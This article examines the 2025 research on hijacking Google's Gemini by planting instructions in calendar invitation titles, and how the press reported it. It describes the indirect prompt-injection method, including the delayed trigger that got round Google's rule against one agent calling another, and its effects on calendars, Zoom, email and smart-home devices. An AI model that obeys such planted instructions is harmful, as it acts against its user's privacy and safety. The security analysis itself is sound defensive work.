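# Press reception of "Invitation Is All You Need", the 2025 research on hijacking Google's Gemini through calendar invitations

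## What did the researchers show, and what had Google fixed before the story broke?

In August 2025, three researchers in Israel published "Invitation Is All You Need", a study of the security of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They showed that an outsider could make Gemini do things its user hadn't asked for by writing instructions into the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The instructions took effect once the user asked Gemini about the week's appointments. In some tests, Gemini deleted appointments or started a video call. In three, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights in a flat.

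Ben Nassi, the first author, joined the engineering faculty of Tel Aviv University in 2025 after a research fellowship at the Technion in Haifa. According to the biography accompanying Nassi's talk *From prompt injection to Promptware*, Nassi has also sat on the Asian and European boards of Black Hat, a series of security conferences, since 2022. Stav Cohen was a doctoral student at the Technion. Or Yair led the security research team at SafeBreach, which sells software that customers use to simulate attacks on their own systems. The week before the talk, SafeBreach (2025) announced that the three would speak at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 6 August and at DEF CON, the hackers' convention in the same city, on 10 August.

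### How a calendar entry becomes an instruction

Gemini is built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce text and, in an assistant, to decide which actions to take. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how this central LLM takes the user's request, plans the steps and passes each step to an agent, which is an LLM connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. One agent manages the calendar, another manages email, and a third works through Google Home, the system that controls connected lights, thermostats and locks.

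Suppose the user asks what is on this week. The central LLM calls the calendar agent, which fetches the titles of the appointments as text. These join the user's request in the session's context, the running text from which the LLM works out what to do next. In a later paper, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), including Nassi, attribute the whole problem to LLMs' inability to reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. A title such as "Dentist, 3 pm" does no harm, but if the sender of an invitation words its title as an order, the LLM may carry it out.

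Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in material that an assistant reads for its user, and the assistant follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), two years before the Gemini research, and tried it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. They also warned that a personal assistant could read a hostile email and act on it.

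Nassi and his co-authors tested the known flaw in a product with many tools attached and traced the consequences. They call the hostile text promptware, meaning prompts written to work like malware against an LLM application or its users. On their project site, Nassi, Cohen and Yair distinguish promptware, which is the threat, from indirect prompt injection, which is only one of the ways it gets in. Brodt and colleagues later narrowed the definition to malware that a prompt triggers by exploiting the LLM itself, which excludes ordinary software bugs in AI products.

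In the smart-home tests, the window opened only when the user said thanks, a moment after Gemini had read the calendar.

The attack needed a delay because of a precaution Google had already taken. Only the central LLM could start an agent, and each agent returned only its output, not its working text. A calendar agent that had just read a poisoned title therefore could not call Google Home to open a window. But its output had to go back to the central LLM for the user to get an answer, and that output included the planted text. The text asked for an action later, once the user had made some ordinary reply. When the reply came, the central LLM was handling a new turn in the conversation and could call any agent, and it called Google Home. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had used this kind of delay against Gemini's memory earlier in 2025, and "Invitation Is All You Need" cites that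 work.

### The fourteen scenarios

Nassi and colleagues sort their 14 scenarios into five classes by how far the planted text gets from where it entered.

| Class | What happens | Scenarios | New demonstration described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text steers the assistant for one session | Abusive content; spam; phishing | Abuse and spam, yes; phishing, no |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters the assistant's saved memory and affects later sessions | Disinformation | No |
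| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events | Yes |
| Automatic agent invocation | One agent reads the text and a different agent acts | Opening windows; switching on a boiler; controlling lights | Yes, all three |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant launches other apps on the phone | Downloading a file; locating the user; streaming video over Zoom; leaking meeting titles; leaking emails; a self-spreading worm | All except the worm |

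The three physical effects all belong to automatic agent invocation, and all three ran through the Gemini app on a phone. They need a home with the right equipment, of course: the "window" is one with an internet connection. The authors print a still from the video of each. (Their appendix gives the window's text a second time where the text for the lights should be, presumably a slip in copying.)

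The other demonstrations vary considerably in seriousness. In the abuse test, Google Assistant read insults aloud in place of the week's appointments. In the spam test, Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project, with a link, after the user thanked it. The calendar test removed a random event. The scenarios in which Gemini launched other apps worked only on Android, because they rely on permissions that Android gives the assistant. In one, Gemini opened a web page whose server could estimate the phone's location from its network address, but only to the level of a town or neighbourhood. In another, Gemini joined a Zoom meeting that the attacker controlled, with the camera on.

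The researchers' summary uses the phrase "exfiltrating a user's emails", which is broader than what they tested. The test sent only the subject line of an email from the phone, and the calendar version leaked the titles of six meetings. Subject lines can matter, though. Witts (2025), in *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, a report from the Black Hat session for the trade site Expert Insights, repeats the speakers' example of a subject line announcing a $50 million funding round.

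The researchers ran all the tests in a controlled setting on their own Gemini accounts. The "victim" in the videos is a member of the team, and no outsider had appointments deleted or windows opened.

The researchers write that they filmed all 14 demonstrations and sent the videos to Google, but their paper supports only eleven. For disinformation, they cite Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini's memory and state that they add no demonstration of their own, including the scenario to complete the risk assessment. They infer phishing from the spam test, reasoning that a link to a Kickstarter page could as easily have led to a page that collects passwords. The worm is a proposal. They argue that an attacker who can extract email addresses could send the same hostile message to those addresses, then repeat the process from each new victim. Witts also reports that the speakers presented the worm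 as something attackers could potentially build. For phishing, however, Witts describes a disguised malicious link, so the version presented on stage may have gone further than the one in the paper.

The short list of outcomes at the top of the researchers' project site has nine entries and leaves out phishing, disinformation and the worm. This seems a more careful way to advertise the work than the figure of 15 exploits in SafeBreach's announcement and Witts's report. The numbers may differ because of how the attacks were counted, since the study lists the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email.

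According to the project site, a simple calendar invitation was enough for every attack in the study, but the email leak began with an email. The paper also names shared documents as a third way in. Its summary table lists them as the route for the abuse and spam tests, while its text describes those tests as running through meeting titles. These discrepancies don't affect the smart-home results, which the researchers describe consistently. After an invitation was sent, the user asked Gemini about the calendar and thanked it, and Gemini then operated the window, the boiler or the lights.

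### What Google knew and when

The researchers followed coordinated disclosure, telling Google privately and publishing only after it had had time to fix the flaw. On 22 February 2025 they sent a detailed report with videos through Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and asked a few Google employees they knew of to escalate it. Google asked for 90 days. The researchers agreed, and the two sides met online on 6 March. The 90 days, counted from the report, ended on 23 May, but Google had more than five months before the talk. Google also paid the team a bounty, according to Witts.

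The first public sign came on 13 June. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) mentions calendar invitations among the places where hostile instructions can hide, and thanks Nassi, Cohen and Yair by name. It has nothing about windows or boilers, and a reader in June could not have worked out from it what the three had done. Google describes a version of Gemini trained on examples of such attacks, with five further defences around it:

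1. Classifiers, which are separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails, files and the like and remove them before Gemini answers.
2. Reminders, placed around the outside material, that the LLM should stick to the user's task and ignore instructions in the content.
3. Filters that refuse to display images from outside addresses and strip suspicious links from Gemini's replies.
4. User confirmation, which makes the assistant ask its user before it takes a sensitive action, such as deleting a calendar event.
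5. Notices that tell users when Google has blocked something, with a link to an explanation.

The fourth measure is the most relevant to the attack on the flat. According to Google's longer statement, printed as an appendix to the paper, user confirmation now extends to risky operations that control devices or cross from one application to another. The user's word of thanks, which used to open the window, should now bring up a question on the screen. How much this protects users depends on whether they read the question before agreeing.

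Nassi and colleagues note that when they ran their experiments, these defences were either not yet in place or did not work. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam* said it was unclear when, between the February report and the June post, the fixes had arrived. Google's own notices narrow that window somewhat and move it later. The 13 June post described the classifiers as still "in the process of rolling out", and a release note from the same day (Google, 2025) listed the whole package as "rolling out now" for both personal accounts and business customers. Google's usual limit for a rollout is 15 working days, which would put the end of this one in early July.

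On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. In it, Google called the techniques "theoretical" and said it had rolled out the defences to all users before the disclosure. If so, the attacks had stopped working some weeks before the public heard about them in August. The evidence comes from Google, which says it reran the researchers' original prompts, along with many variations, and that the defences held. The researchers credit no one else with checking this and report no second round of tests of their own.

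The researchers estimate how much defences could help, but for the measures they recommend, which only partly overlap with Google's. One measure would have the assistant work out its answer twice, with and without the outside material, and ask the user whenever the results differ. Another would stop agents from setting off further actions in a chain. The researchers also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before an action and a button to reverse it afterwards. They judge that with the main preventive measures in place, an attacker would need real expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. They reached this estimate by reasoning and did not test it experimentally. In a follow-up post, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem one "solves" before moving on.

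### The Jeep comparison

The researchers openly wanted to change minds, which is why they went as far as hijacking a boiler. "Invitation Is All You Need" argues that for a decade, academic attacks on AI meant making tiny alterations to images so that a classifier mislabeled them. Those attacks tended to require inside access to the model, expensive hardware and specialist training, so people who defend real systems came to regard them as exotic. The paper argues that attacking an assistant like Gemini requires none of these, and it rates 73% of its scenarios as a high to critical risk.

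In 2015, Charlie Miller presented a remote attack on an unmodified Jeep Cherokee at Black Hat. The researchers believe that attack, along with two earlier academic papers on car hacking, fundamentally changed how the industry thought about the security of connected vehicles. They hope "Invitation Is All You Need" will be a similar "wake-up call" for LLMs. Their scoring method also comes from the car industry's security standard.

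"Invitation Is All You Need" cites the Jeep hack as a precedent for changing an industry's mind before the worst happens. The attacks on Gemini were less dangerous by the paper's own scale, which reserves the top safety grade for life-threatening outcomes, such as the remote hijacking of a moving car. Opening the window gets the next grade down, because a burglar might climb in, and controlling the boiler and the lights gets the one below that. The researchers expect manufacturers to put LLMs into autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, where the same confusion between data and instructions could injure someone, but they tested neither.

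## How did the press present an AI agent acting in a home?

The researchers, Nassi, Cohen and Yair, wanted an audience well beyond security conferences. Their project site had sections for press coverage, podcasts and short videos, as well as two trailers, one "By Albus Dumbledore" and the other "By Seinfeld". Sites for gadget buyers, Android users and security staff ran the story between 6 and 11 August 2025. Much of the coverage drew on Wired, the American technology magazine, which had interviewed a manager at Google. Wired's account appears below only as other outlets quoted or summarised it.

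### How the story travelled

Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) and BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini* all credit Wired. So do two articles from smaller outlets, Turner's *New Study Shows How Calendar Invites Can Control Google Gemini* on the technology site Digit and *Gemini AI Hijacked via Google Calendar in Smart Home Attack* on the Australian trade site ChannelNews.

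Nearly everything these articles have from Google comes from Wired's interview with Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, the company's office software. Engadget quotes Wen on how rare real attacks are. Turner and ChannelNews both quote his remark that the research "directly accelerated" Google's defences. *Researchers Show How Google Gemini Can Be Exploited to Control Smart Homes* (Ramirez, 2025), in SQ Magazine, also includes remarks by Wen but doesn't mention where they were first published. Someone who read all four articles might have thought that Google had spoken to each outlet separately.

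Other outlets drew on SafeBreach, the company where Yair worked. Hackread interviewed SafeBreach's team before the talk for *New Promptware Attack Hijacks User's Gemini AI Via Google Calendar Invite*. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam, revealing a user's location* relies on the company's written account, and the trade site Information Security Buzz seems to as well. Both articles list seven effects in the same order, with effects on the home fourth.

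At least two more articles retold another outlet's coverage. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* credits BleepingComputer, a security news site. *Promptware Vulnerability Exposes Google Home Devices to Gemini AI Exploits* (Apostol, 2025) credits ZDNET.

Few writers worked directly from the research. The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt* draws on the paper and reprints its diagrams. *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*, Constantinescu's (2025) summary for the antivirus company Bitdefender, also draws on the paper. Witts reported from the conference.

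How the story reached the outlets affected whom they credited. Hackread, Tom's Hardware, Tom's Guide and Information Security Buzz all present the work as SafeBreach's, although first author Nassi and co-author Cohen both came from universities. ChannelNews mentions only Tel Aviv University.

Some of the borrowing is harder to trace. Turner's last paragraphs closely match The Decoder's. Both writers mention the old trick of telling a model to ignore its instructions, report that every major assistant has failed at least one critical security test, and list the same three safeguards from Google. Neither writer names the test or mentions the other's article.

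### What came first and what came last

| Outlet | Worked mainly from | Headline stresses | Where the fix appears | Quotes Google? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | Wired | The home | Not stated | Yes |
| Android Authority | Wired | The home | Third summary point | Paraphrase |
| BGR | Wired | The home | Not stated; faster defences, midway | Paraphrase |
| Tom's Guide | BleepingComputer | The home, then stolen data | Last paragraph | No |
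| Ramirez | No source given | The home | Fourth summary point, as protections on their way | Yes |
| The Decoder | The paper | The invitation | Late, under its own subheading | Paraphrase |
| Tom's Hardware | SafeBreach | Spam, location, private messages | Midway | No |
| Hackread | SafeBreach | The invitation | Near the end | No |
| Witts | The talk | The invitation | Late | No |
| Constantinescu | The paper | The invitation | Late | No |
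| Information Security Buzz | SafeBreach | The invitation | Late | One word |

The headlines divide fairly clearly by audience. The outlets that put the home first write mostly for consumers, and every retelling of Wired's story in the table also put the home first. The outlets that write for security staff put the invitation first, though their opening sentences vary more. Witts mentions smart-home devices straight after the headline, The Decoder opens with leaked data and then the devices, and Hackread opens with spying and theft.

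Neither order misrepresents the study. Nassi and colleagues give their top overall risk rating to four scenarios: opening the window, streaming video of the user, leaking emails and the proposed worm. They rate the boiler and the lights two grades lower. A headline about the home is therefore justified by the rating for the window, but it gives the lights more prominence than their rating supports.

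The treatment of the fix is a bigger problem. None of the eleven outlets put it in the headline. Android Authority did well to include it in the summary points, and Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* did better, with a line directly under the headline reporting Google's statement that the bug was fixed. Engadget said only that Google had used the results to speed up its work on better tools, and BGR described an "uptick" in the rollout of defences. Neither reported Google's statement that its defences already stopped these attacks, which anyone with a connected boiler would presumably want to know first.

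Of the eleven, only Ramirez quotes an outside expert, Johann Rehberger, who called the work a major escalation and said the researchers had shown "real implications in the physical world". Rehberger knew the subject well but also had a connection to the work, since the smart-home attack depends on the kind of delay he had used against Gemini earlier that year.

Android Authority's summary attributes to "experts" a warning that similar flaws remain, but the only warnings in the article come from the researchers who did the study. ChannelNews also cites experts without naming any. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, did give his own opinion. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, on Schneier on Security, he wrote one line above the paper's abstract, calling the work "really good research on practical attacks".

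### Two different stories about the same flat

The consumer press treated the research as a story about whether to let a chatbot run the house. Android Authority's writer, who owns no smart-home devices, felt vindicated and was content with lights that nobody can switch off remotely. Ramirez wrote that the story "blew my mind", because AI flaws usually seem abstract and this one was physical. BGR placed the research among earlier attempts to break AI, including one to make it feel pain, and mentioned people who fear that AI endangers humanity.

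The Android Authority writer's relief is only partly justified, because 11 of the 14 scenarios need no smart-home equipment. A person with ordinary light switches and an Android phone could still have ended up on camera in a stranger's Zoom meeting. Android Authority describes the scenarios involving video calls and emails as "more invasive" than the ones involving devices, but then goes back to discussing the lights.

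Nathaniel Mott of Tom's Hardware was less impressed. He joked about the victim's habit of thanking an automaton and pointed out that companies have been shipping flawed technology and patching it for decades. He still thought this case more alarming than most, because companies were rushing chatbots into nearly every product. On 12 August, a reader complained in reply about smart appliances, electronic door locks and automatic payments, and accused the industry of inventing "doors" that need locks for no apparent reason. The reader started with home appliances, which the article had put fourth in a list.

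Security writers were more interested in lateral movement, in which an intruder gets into one part of a system and uses it to reach others. Witts describes two kinds in the Gemini work, one between Gemini's agents and the other from Gemini to apps such as Zoom. On this view, the window matters because a calendar agent had no legitimate reason to open it. An attacker could take the same path to a company's email or files, which most of Witts's readers have to protect.

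This emphasis is closer to what the researchers present as new. Nassi and colleagues list movement between apps on the same device among their contributions, ahead of the physical effects, and contrast it with an earlier AI worm that spread from one user's assistant to another's. Witts calls it movement between devices, which is slightly inaccurate because Gemini and Zoom were on the same phone. Information Security Buzz went further and called it a leap that traditional malware "can't always manage". That may be true, but the article includes no comparison to support it.

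The two kinds of outlet also gave different advice, when they gave any. Information Security Buzz told security teams to carry out formal risk assessments and deploy defences at once. Witts passed on the speakers' suggestion that organisations use their scoring method. The researchers recommended that ordinary users check which permissions the assistant has and keep only the necessary ones, but none of the five outlets in the table that led with the home repeated this. TMCnet's *Hackers Exploit Google Gemini to Hijack Smart Home Devices*, a blog post by the chief executive of a business-technology publisher, gives similar advice but is much less reliable in other respects.

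### Was it the first physical attack?

Several outlets reported that the research was the first to use an attack on generative AI to cause a physical effect. The claim became firmer as outlets repeated it. BGR wrote that the researchers "say they believe this might be the first time". ChannelNews kept the attribution but dropped the doubt, writing that they "say this is the first time". Turner made the claim without attribution, qualifying it with "may", and some paragraphs later attributed a narrower version to the team. Ramirez wrote that people were "now" calling the attack one of the first such exploits, without saying who they were. TMCnet stated as fact that it was one of the first documented examples.

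Most of the outlets in the table did not call the attack a first, and neither did the researchers in writing. Their paper and project site both argue that promptware can cross from the digital world into the physical one. BGR's wording suggests that the researchers told a journalist, with a hedge, that the attack was a first.

The claim is wrong as ChannelNews worded it, because researchers had already used hostile prompts in 2024 to make LLM-controlled robots carry out harmful physical actions. Those attackers gave their prompts to the robot's LLM. In the Gemini tests, the attacker never spoke to the assistant and needed no access to the flat, and people already had the product on their phones.

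The research might still be the first public demonstration of indirect prompt injection operating devices in a home through a mass-market assistant, which is a narrower claim. Turner's second version comes closest to that claim. It calls the work the first documented case of prompt injection moving from digital manipulation to the control of physical devices, but it would need the word "indirect" to exclude the robot research. None of these outlets mentioned the robot research or asked anyone outside the team whether the claim was true.

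### What changed in the retelling

The most common mistake was to say that the attacks needed no action from the user. Tom's Guide wrote in a subheading that they "don't require any user interaction", but in the article itself the victim has to ask Gemini about the day's events. Information Security Buzz wrote that the attack worked "without a single click" and then described the victim asking the same question.

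Nassi and colleagues had anticipated this argument. In security, a "zero-click" attack needs no action from the victim, and a "one-click" attack needs one, such as opening a link. The researchers call theirs a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to ask Gemini about meetings or emails, but people already check those several times a day. They expect true zero-click versions to follow, aimed at products that process incoming messages automatically. Tom's Guide and Information Security Buzz presented the existing attack as zero-click, though the researchers had only predicted such versions.

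For the attacks on the home, even "half a click" understates what the user had to do, since they also had to reply to Gemini after hearing about the calendar. BGR left out this reply and described the devices as responding to the request for a summary. The omission makes the attack look simpler than it was and hides its most interesting part, the delay that got around Google's rule against one agent starting another.

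The reported number of attacks also varied. Most outlets gave 14, while Witts gave 15. The researchers' own percentage seems to be based on 15, with Zoom counted twice. In their text, they rate ten of 14 scenarios as high risk or worse, which is 71%, but they report 73%, which is eleven of 15. ChannelNews wrongly reported 14 ways to exploit Gemini "beyond" the control of home devices. The 14 include attacks on the home, as BGR explained.

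Writers disagreed about the location of the hostile text, which was in the invitation's title. Turner wrote that it was in the event's description, and TMCnet described white text on a white background, which the researchers never mention. TMCnet's post carries a note that AI may have helped write parts of it. Tom's Guide better explained why a victim might not notice the text. The calendar display shows only a few events at first, so a title further down can stay out of sight while Gemini still reads it.

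Accounts differ even on what moved in the flat. The researchers describe windows, but Turner, Ramirez and TMCnet mention shutters. The difference could matter to the window's safety rating, which assumes a burglar could climb in. If only a shutter opened, the burglar could see into the room, but the glass would still be in the way. Witts writes that Gemini opened the windows, then a few sentences later that a video shows it closing them. The outlets also differ on whether Gemini turned the lights on or off, which is understandable because the paper describes it turning them on and the project site describes it turning them off.

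Other slips changed how serious the problem seemed. Witts reported "severe privacy, financial, and operational damage". The researchers rate some of the privacy effects as severe, but they rate the financial damage as moderate at worst and the operational damage as minor. Ramirez attributed to the paper a sentence saying that LLM applications are more susceptible to promptware than to "many traditional security issues". In the published paper, the researchers compare promptware only with attacks that exploit memory-safety bugs, one class of software flaw, and they present the comparison as their belief.

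Constantinescu was too reassuring in writing that the researchers had "confirmed" that Google's measures reduced the risk to between very low and medium. Those ratings are an estimate for the researchers' own proposals, not a measurement of Google's defences.

The word "hackers" could also mislead readers. BGR used it in the headline and switched to "security researchers" in the first sentence. People in the field use the two terms almost interchangeably, but the general public doesn't. Turner opened by saying that hackers had "found a new way" to manipulate Gemini, but attributed the finding to the universities in the same sentence. Saiprasad went further in *Google Issues Warning*, an Analytics Insight article, and told readers that hackers "are using" calendar invitations to deceive Gemini. Saiprasad mentioned in the next sentence that researchers had reported the flaw in February, but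 a reader would still come away believing that a wave of attacks was under way.

Information Security Buzz reported Google's June defences but ended by warning that, until the industry takes such attacks seriously, a calendar invitation "can" open your windows. If Google's account of its defences is right, the invitation used in the research could no longer do this.

The same uncertainty about what kind of event this was appears in a public monitor of harm from AI run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) classifies the demonstration as an "AI Incident" rather than a "hazard", the OECD's term for a risk that has yet to cause harm, because the harm was "realized or at least demonstrated". An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD says it should not be taken as its official view.

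Google called the same techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with a video of a window opening. But the OECD entry also lists consumers as the people affected, although the researchers had tested the attacks only on themselves.

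## How practical was the attack, and who questioned it?

Journalists did little to test whether the attack would work outside a demonstration. Most of the doubts came from Google and security professionals. The researchers also raised and answered several objections to their own work in the paper. A reader of a security blog asked one of the better questions about their risk ratings.

### "Theoretical" and "exceedingly rare"

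Google called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement it asked the researchers to print. Nassi and colleagues, in their title, call attacks on assistants in production "practical and dangerous", and they had attacked the Gemini apps that the public was using at the time. Google's longer statement in the paper's appendix is also hard to reconcile with "theoretical", because it credits the three with helping Google "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". "Theoretical" is defensible only if it means that nobody was known to have used the techniques on a real victim.

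Andy Wen, the Google manager whom Wired interviewed, called real-world prompt injection attacks "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget. Engadget repeated the phrase just under its headline but gave no figures. The researchers don't dispute the claim, and they list the scarcity of real attacks among the reasons why companies underestimate the danger.

By late 2026, Wen's description still seems right for attacks on people's homes, but it is out of date for prompt injection as a whole. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's own incident responders, covers break-ins in March 2026 by a group called TeamPCP, which tampered with software that other companies rely on. Among other methods, the group used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its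 first case of attackers using planted text to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers pushed their websites up the search results and hid instructions for AI agents in the pages. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam.

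Only a handful of victims are known so far, according to Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). Darktrace is a security vendor with no obvious reason to play the threat down.

Google searched monthly archives of the public web, each containing two to three billion pages, and found that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the planted text was harmless or self-interested, such as pranks, attempts to get a business recommended and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

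*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from a similar archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The researchers also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test whether such injections work. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading a page as plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when the models could see the page's structure. These rates can't be applied to the Gemini attack, because Nassi and colleagues wrote their injections for one product and most injections found on the web are far cruder.

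Neither survey could have found an attack like the one in "Invitation Is All You Need", because calendars and inboxes are private. The closest evidence comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 account of what criminals sell to one another. Sellers offered tools, starting at about $150 a month, that generate malicious emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations. The calendar tool hides instructions in what looks like a meeting agenda and tries to make the recipient's AI agent upload company files to the attacker, rather than control devices such as boilers.

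Proofpoint calls these tools experimental. It also suggests a reason attacks are rare, unrelated to their difficulty: deceiving people still works so well that criminals have little incentive to switch. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), an article from November, still reports that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation.

### Would a stranger's invitation reach the calendar?

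Gemini can't read an invitation that isn't in the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from senders they know, or only after they respond by email. With either of the stricter settings, a stranger's invitation would not appear automatically.

Nassi and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that most users are not security experts and have probably kept the default setting. They offer no data, but it's a reasonable guess. Captain (2026) describes invitations that appear automatically as so normal that it is irritating when a website doesn't offer them (*The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*).

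The researchers also point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows. A spouse or a boss might want to locate the user, and a former friend might want to get into the flat. Calendar may already treat such people as known senders, so the middle setting would let their invitations through. This is a good answer where the threat is stalking or a personal grudge, but it gives much less support to the researchers' claim that the attack scales at almost no cost, because scaling means sending invitations to strangers.

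The researchers' remaining reply is that a warning from Google could put people off accepting invitations only from known senders. Google tells users who choose this setting that it may reveal to other senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Perhaps the warning does put people off, but it applies to the middle setting and gives no reason to avoid the strictest one, which Captain recommends.

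Later reports support the researchers on the main point, that uninvited entries do reach people's calendars. Proofpoint's screenshots show a hostile invitation in a calendar whose owner never accepted it. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports that email security companies are warning of a sharp rise in malicious invitations. As the title suggests, a filter can catch the email but leave the appointment on the calendar.

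The settings also don't stop the Zoom attack when it arrives by email, although the researchers demonstrated the smart-home attacks only with invitations.

Captain's article is one of the few journalistic pieces to explain the setting. It came out almost six months after the Black Hat talk and was about a different flaw in Gemini.

### What the user had to do

The window opened only after the user asked about the calendar and then replied to the answer. Rebholz (2025) called this version "a bit more complicated and thus a bit more prone to failing", though "still really creepy", in *Evil Calendar Invites Abuse Google Gemini's Agent* on Evoke Security's website.

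Rebholz had not tested it, but the reasoning is sound. The user might close the app after hearing the appointments or go straight to another request, and Gemini has to carry the planted instruction into the next turn. The same should apply to the attacks that opened Zoom or a web browser. Rebholz notes that those also waited for a thank-you but doesn't call them less reliable.

The delay is a bigger problem for a burglar than for most other attackers, because a burglar can choose when to send the invitation but not when the window opens. It opens after the victim next asks about the calendar and replies politely to the answer, and the victim could be at home at the time. The burglar also has to know that the flat has an internet-connected window, or send the invitation to many people and hope that some of them have one. An attacker who wants to read a victim's email subjects doesn't depend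 on the timing or on a connected window.

"Invitation Is All You Need" gives no success rate for the attack. The researchers filmed their demonstrations but don't report how many attempts each one took. An LLM can respond differently to the same text, so a video proves that the attack can open the window but not how often it does.

### Where the 73% comes from

The researchers' best-known figure is that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. Witts repeated it from the talk, along with the rating "very likely", and questioned neither. The 73% is a share of the scenarios the researchers drew up, not of users at risk or attacks that succeed.

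It comes from a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from car security. They score each scenario for likelihood and for impact, then look up the combination in a grid. Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3. The scores for opening the window are as follows.

| Factor | What the scale measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | From tools that only specialised attackers own (0) to a laptop or phone (3) | 3 |
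| Expertise | From a team of experts (0) to a layperson (3) | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | From about once a year (0) to any time (3) | 3 |
| Knowledge | From the assistant's inner workings (0) to nothing special (3); an email address scores 2 | 2 |
| Preparation | From several months (0) to less than a day (3) | 3 |
| User interaction | From extensive (0) to none (3); a routine question scores 2 | 2 |

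The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

Each scenario is scored for financial, operational, safety and privacy impact, and the highest of the four becomes its impact score. The grid combines this with a second score to give a risk rating.

| Likelihood | Minor impact | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3) | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
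| Likely (1.8 to under 2.4) | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to under 1.8) | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to under 1.2) | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The researchers rate every scenario except phishing as "very likely", so in practice the risk rating depends only on impact, and a moderate impact is enough for "high". They rate the impact of the boiler and lights scenarios as moderate, even though they describe the effect on the user's surroundings as negligible. Remotely switching on a user's lights therefore counts towards the 73%. If the impact of those two scenarios were rated minor, eight of the 14 scenarios (57%) would still be high or above.

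No factor in the risk assessment measures how often an attack succeeds or how many people own the equipment. The researchers assume that their typical user already runs home appliances through Gemini. That is reasonable for assessing the risk to such a user, but of little use for judging the risk to Gemini users in general.

Averaging the factors is a deeper problem than leaving some out, because adding the missing ones would barely change the result. Suppose the method had two more factors, success rate and ownership, and the window scored zero on both. Its average would be 15 / 8, or about 1.9. An attack that never worked, on a window that nobody owned, would still be "likely", and its risk would still be "very high". All ten scenarios that the researchers rate high or above would also stay high or above. Someone estimating a real probability would multiply the chances of each necessary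 step, so a zero for any step would make the result zero.

The rule of taking the highest impact also drew a question. KC, a commenter on Schneier on Security, wondered whether everyone would agree with giving the four kinds of impact equal weight, but added "I'm fine with it". The weighting matters for the window attack, which rates only as severe on safety but critical on privacy, because someone could photograph the resident through the opening. Without the privacy score, its overall risk would fall from critical to very high. The same rule rates the theft of emails as high as the remote hijacking of a moving car.

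The percentage itself is also slightly high: ten of 14 is 71%, and the researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice.

"Invitation Is All You Need" concludes that its recommended defences make an attack unlikely, but that conclusion is more sensitive to small scoring changes than its rating of the original threat. With the defences in place, an attack scores (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17, just under the 1.2 where "unlikely" ends. If an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of several, one factor would rise by a point, and six scenarios, including the window attack, would return to "high". The window attack's original total of 15 points would have to fall to ten before its likelihood dropped below "likely".

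### A practical attack on a flaw without a fix

Bruce Schneier, who had praised the research as practical, worried about prompt injection itself, which Google's repairs could not fix. On Schneier on Security, he called it "a fundamental property of current LLM technology". He argued that because LLMs can't tell commands from data, there is an endless supply of possible attacks and no way to block them as a class. In his view, a solution needs new basic science.

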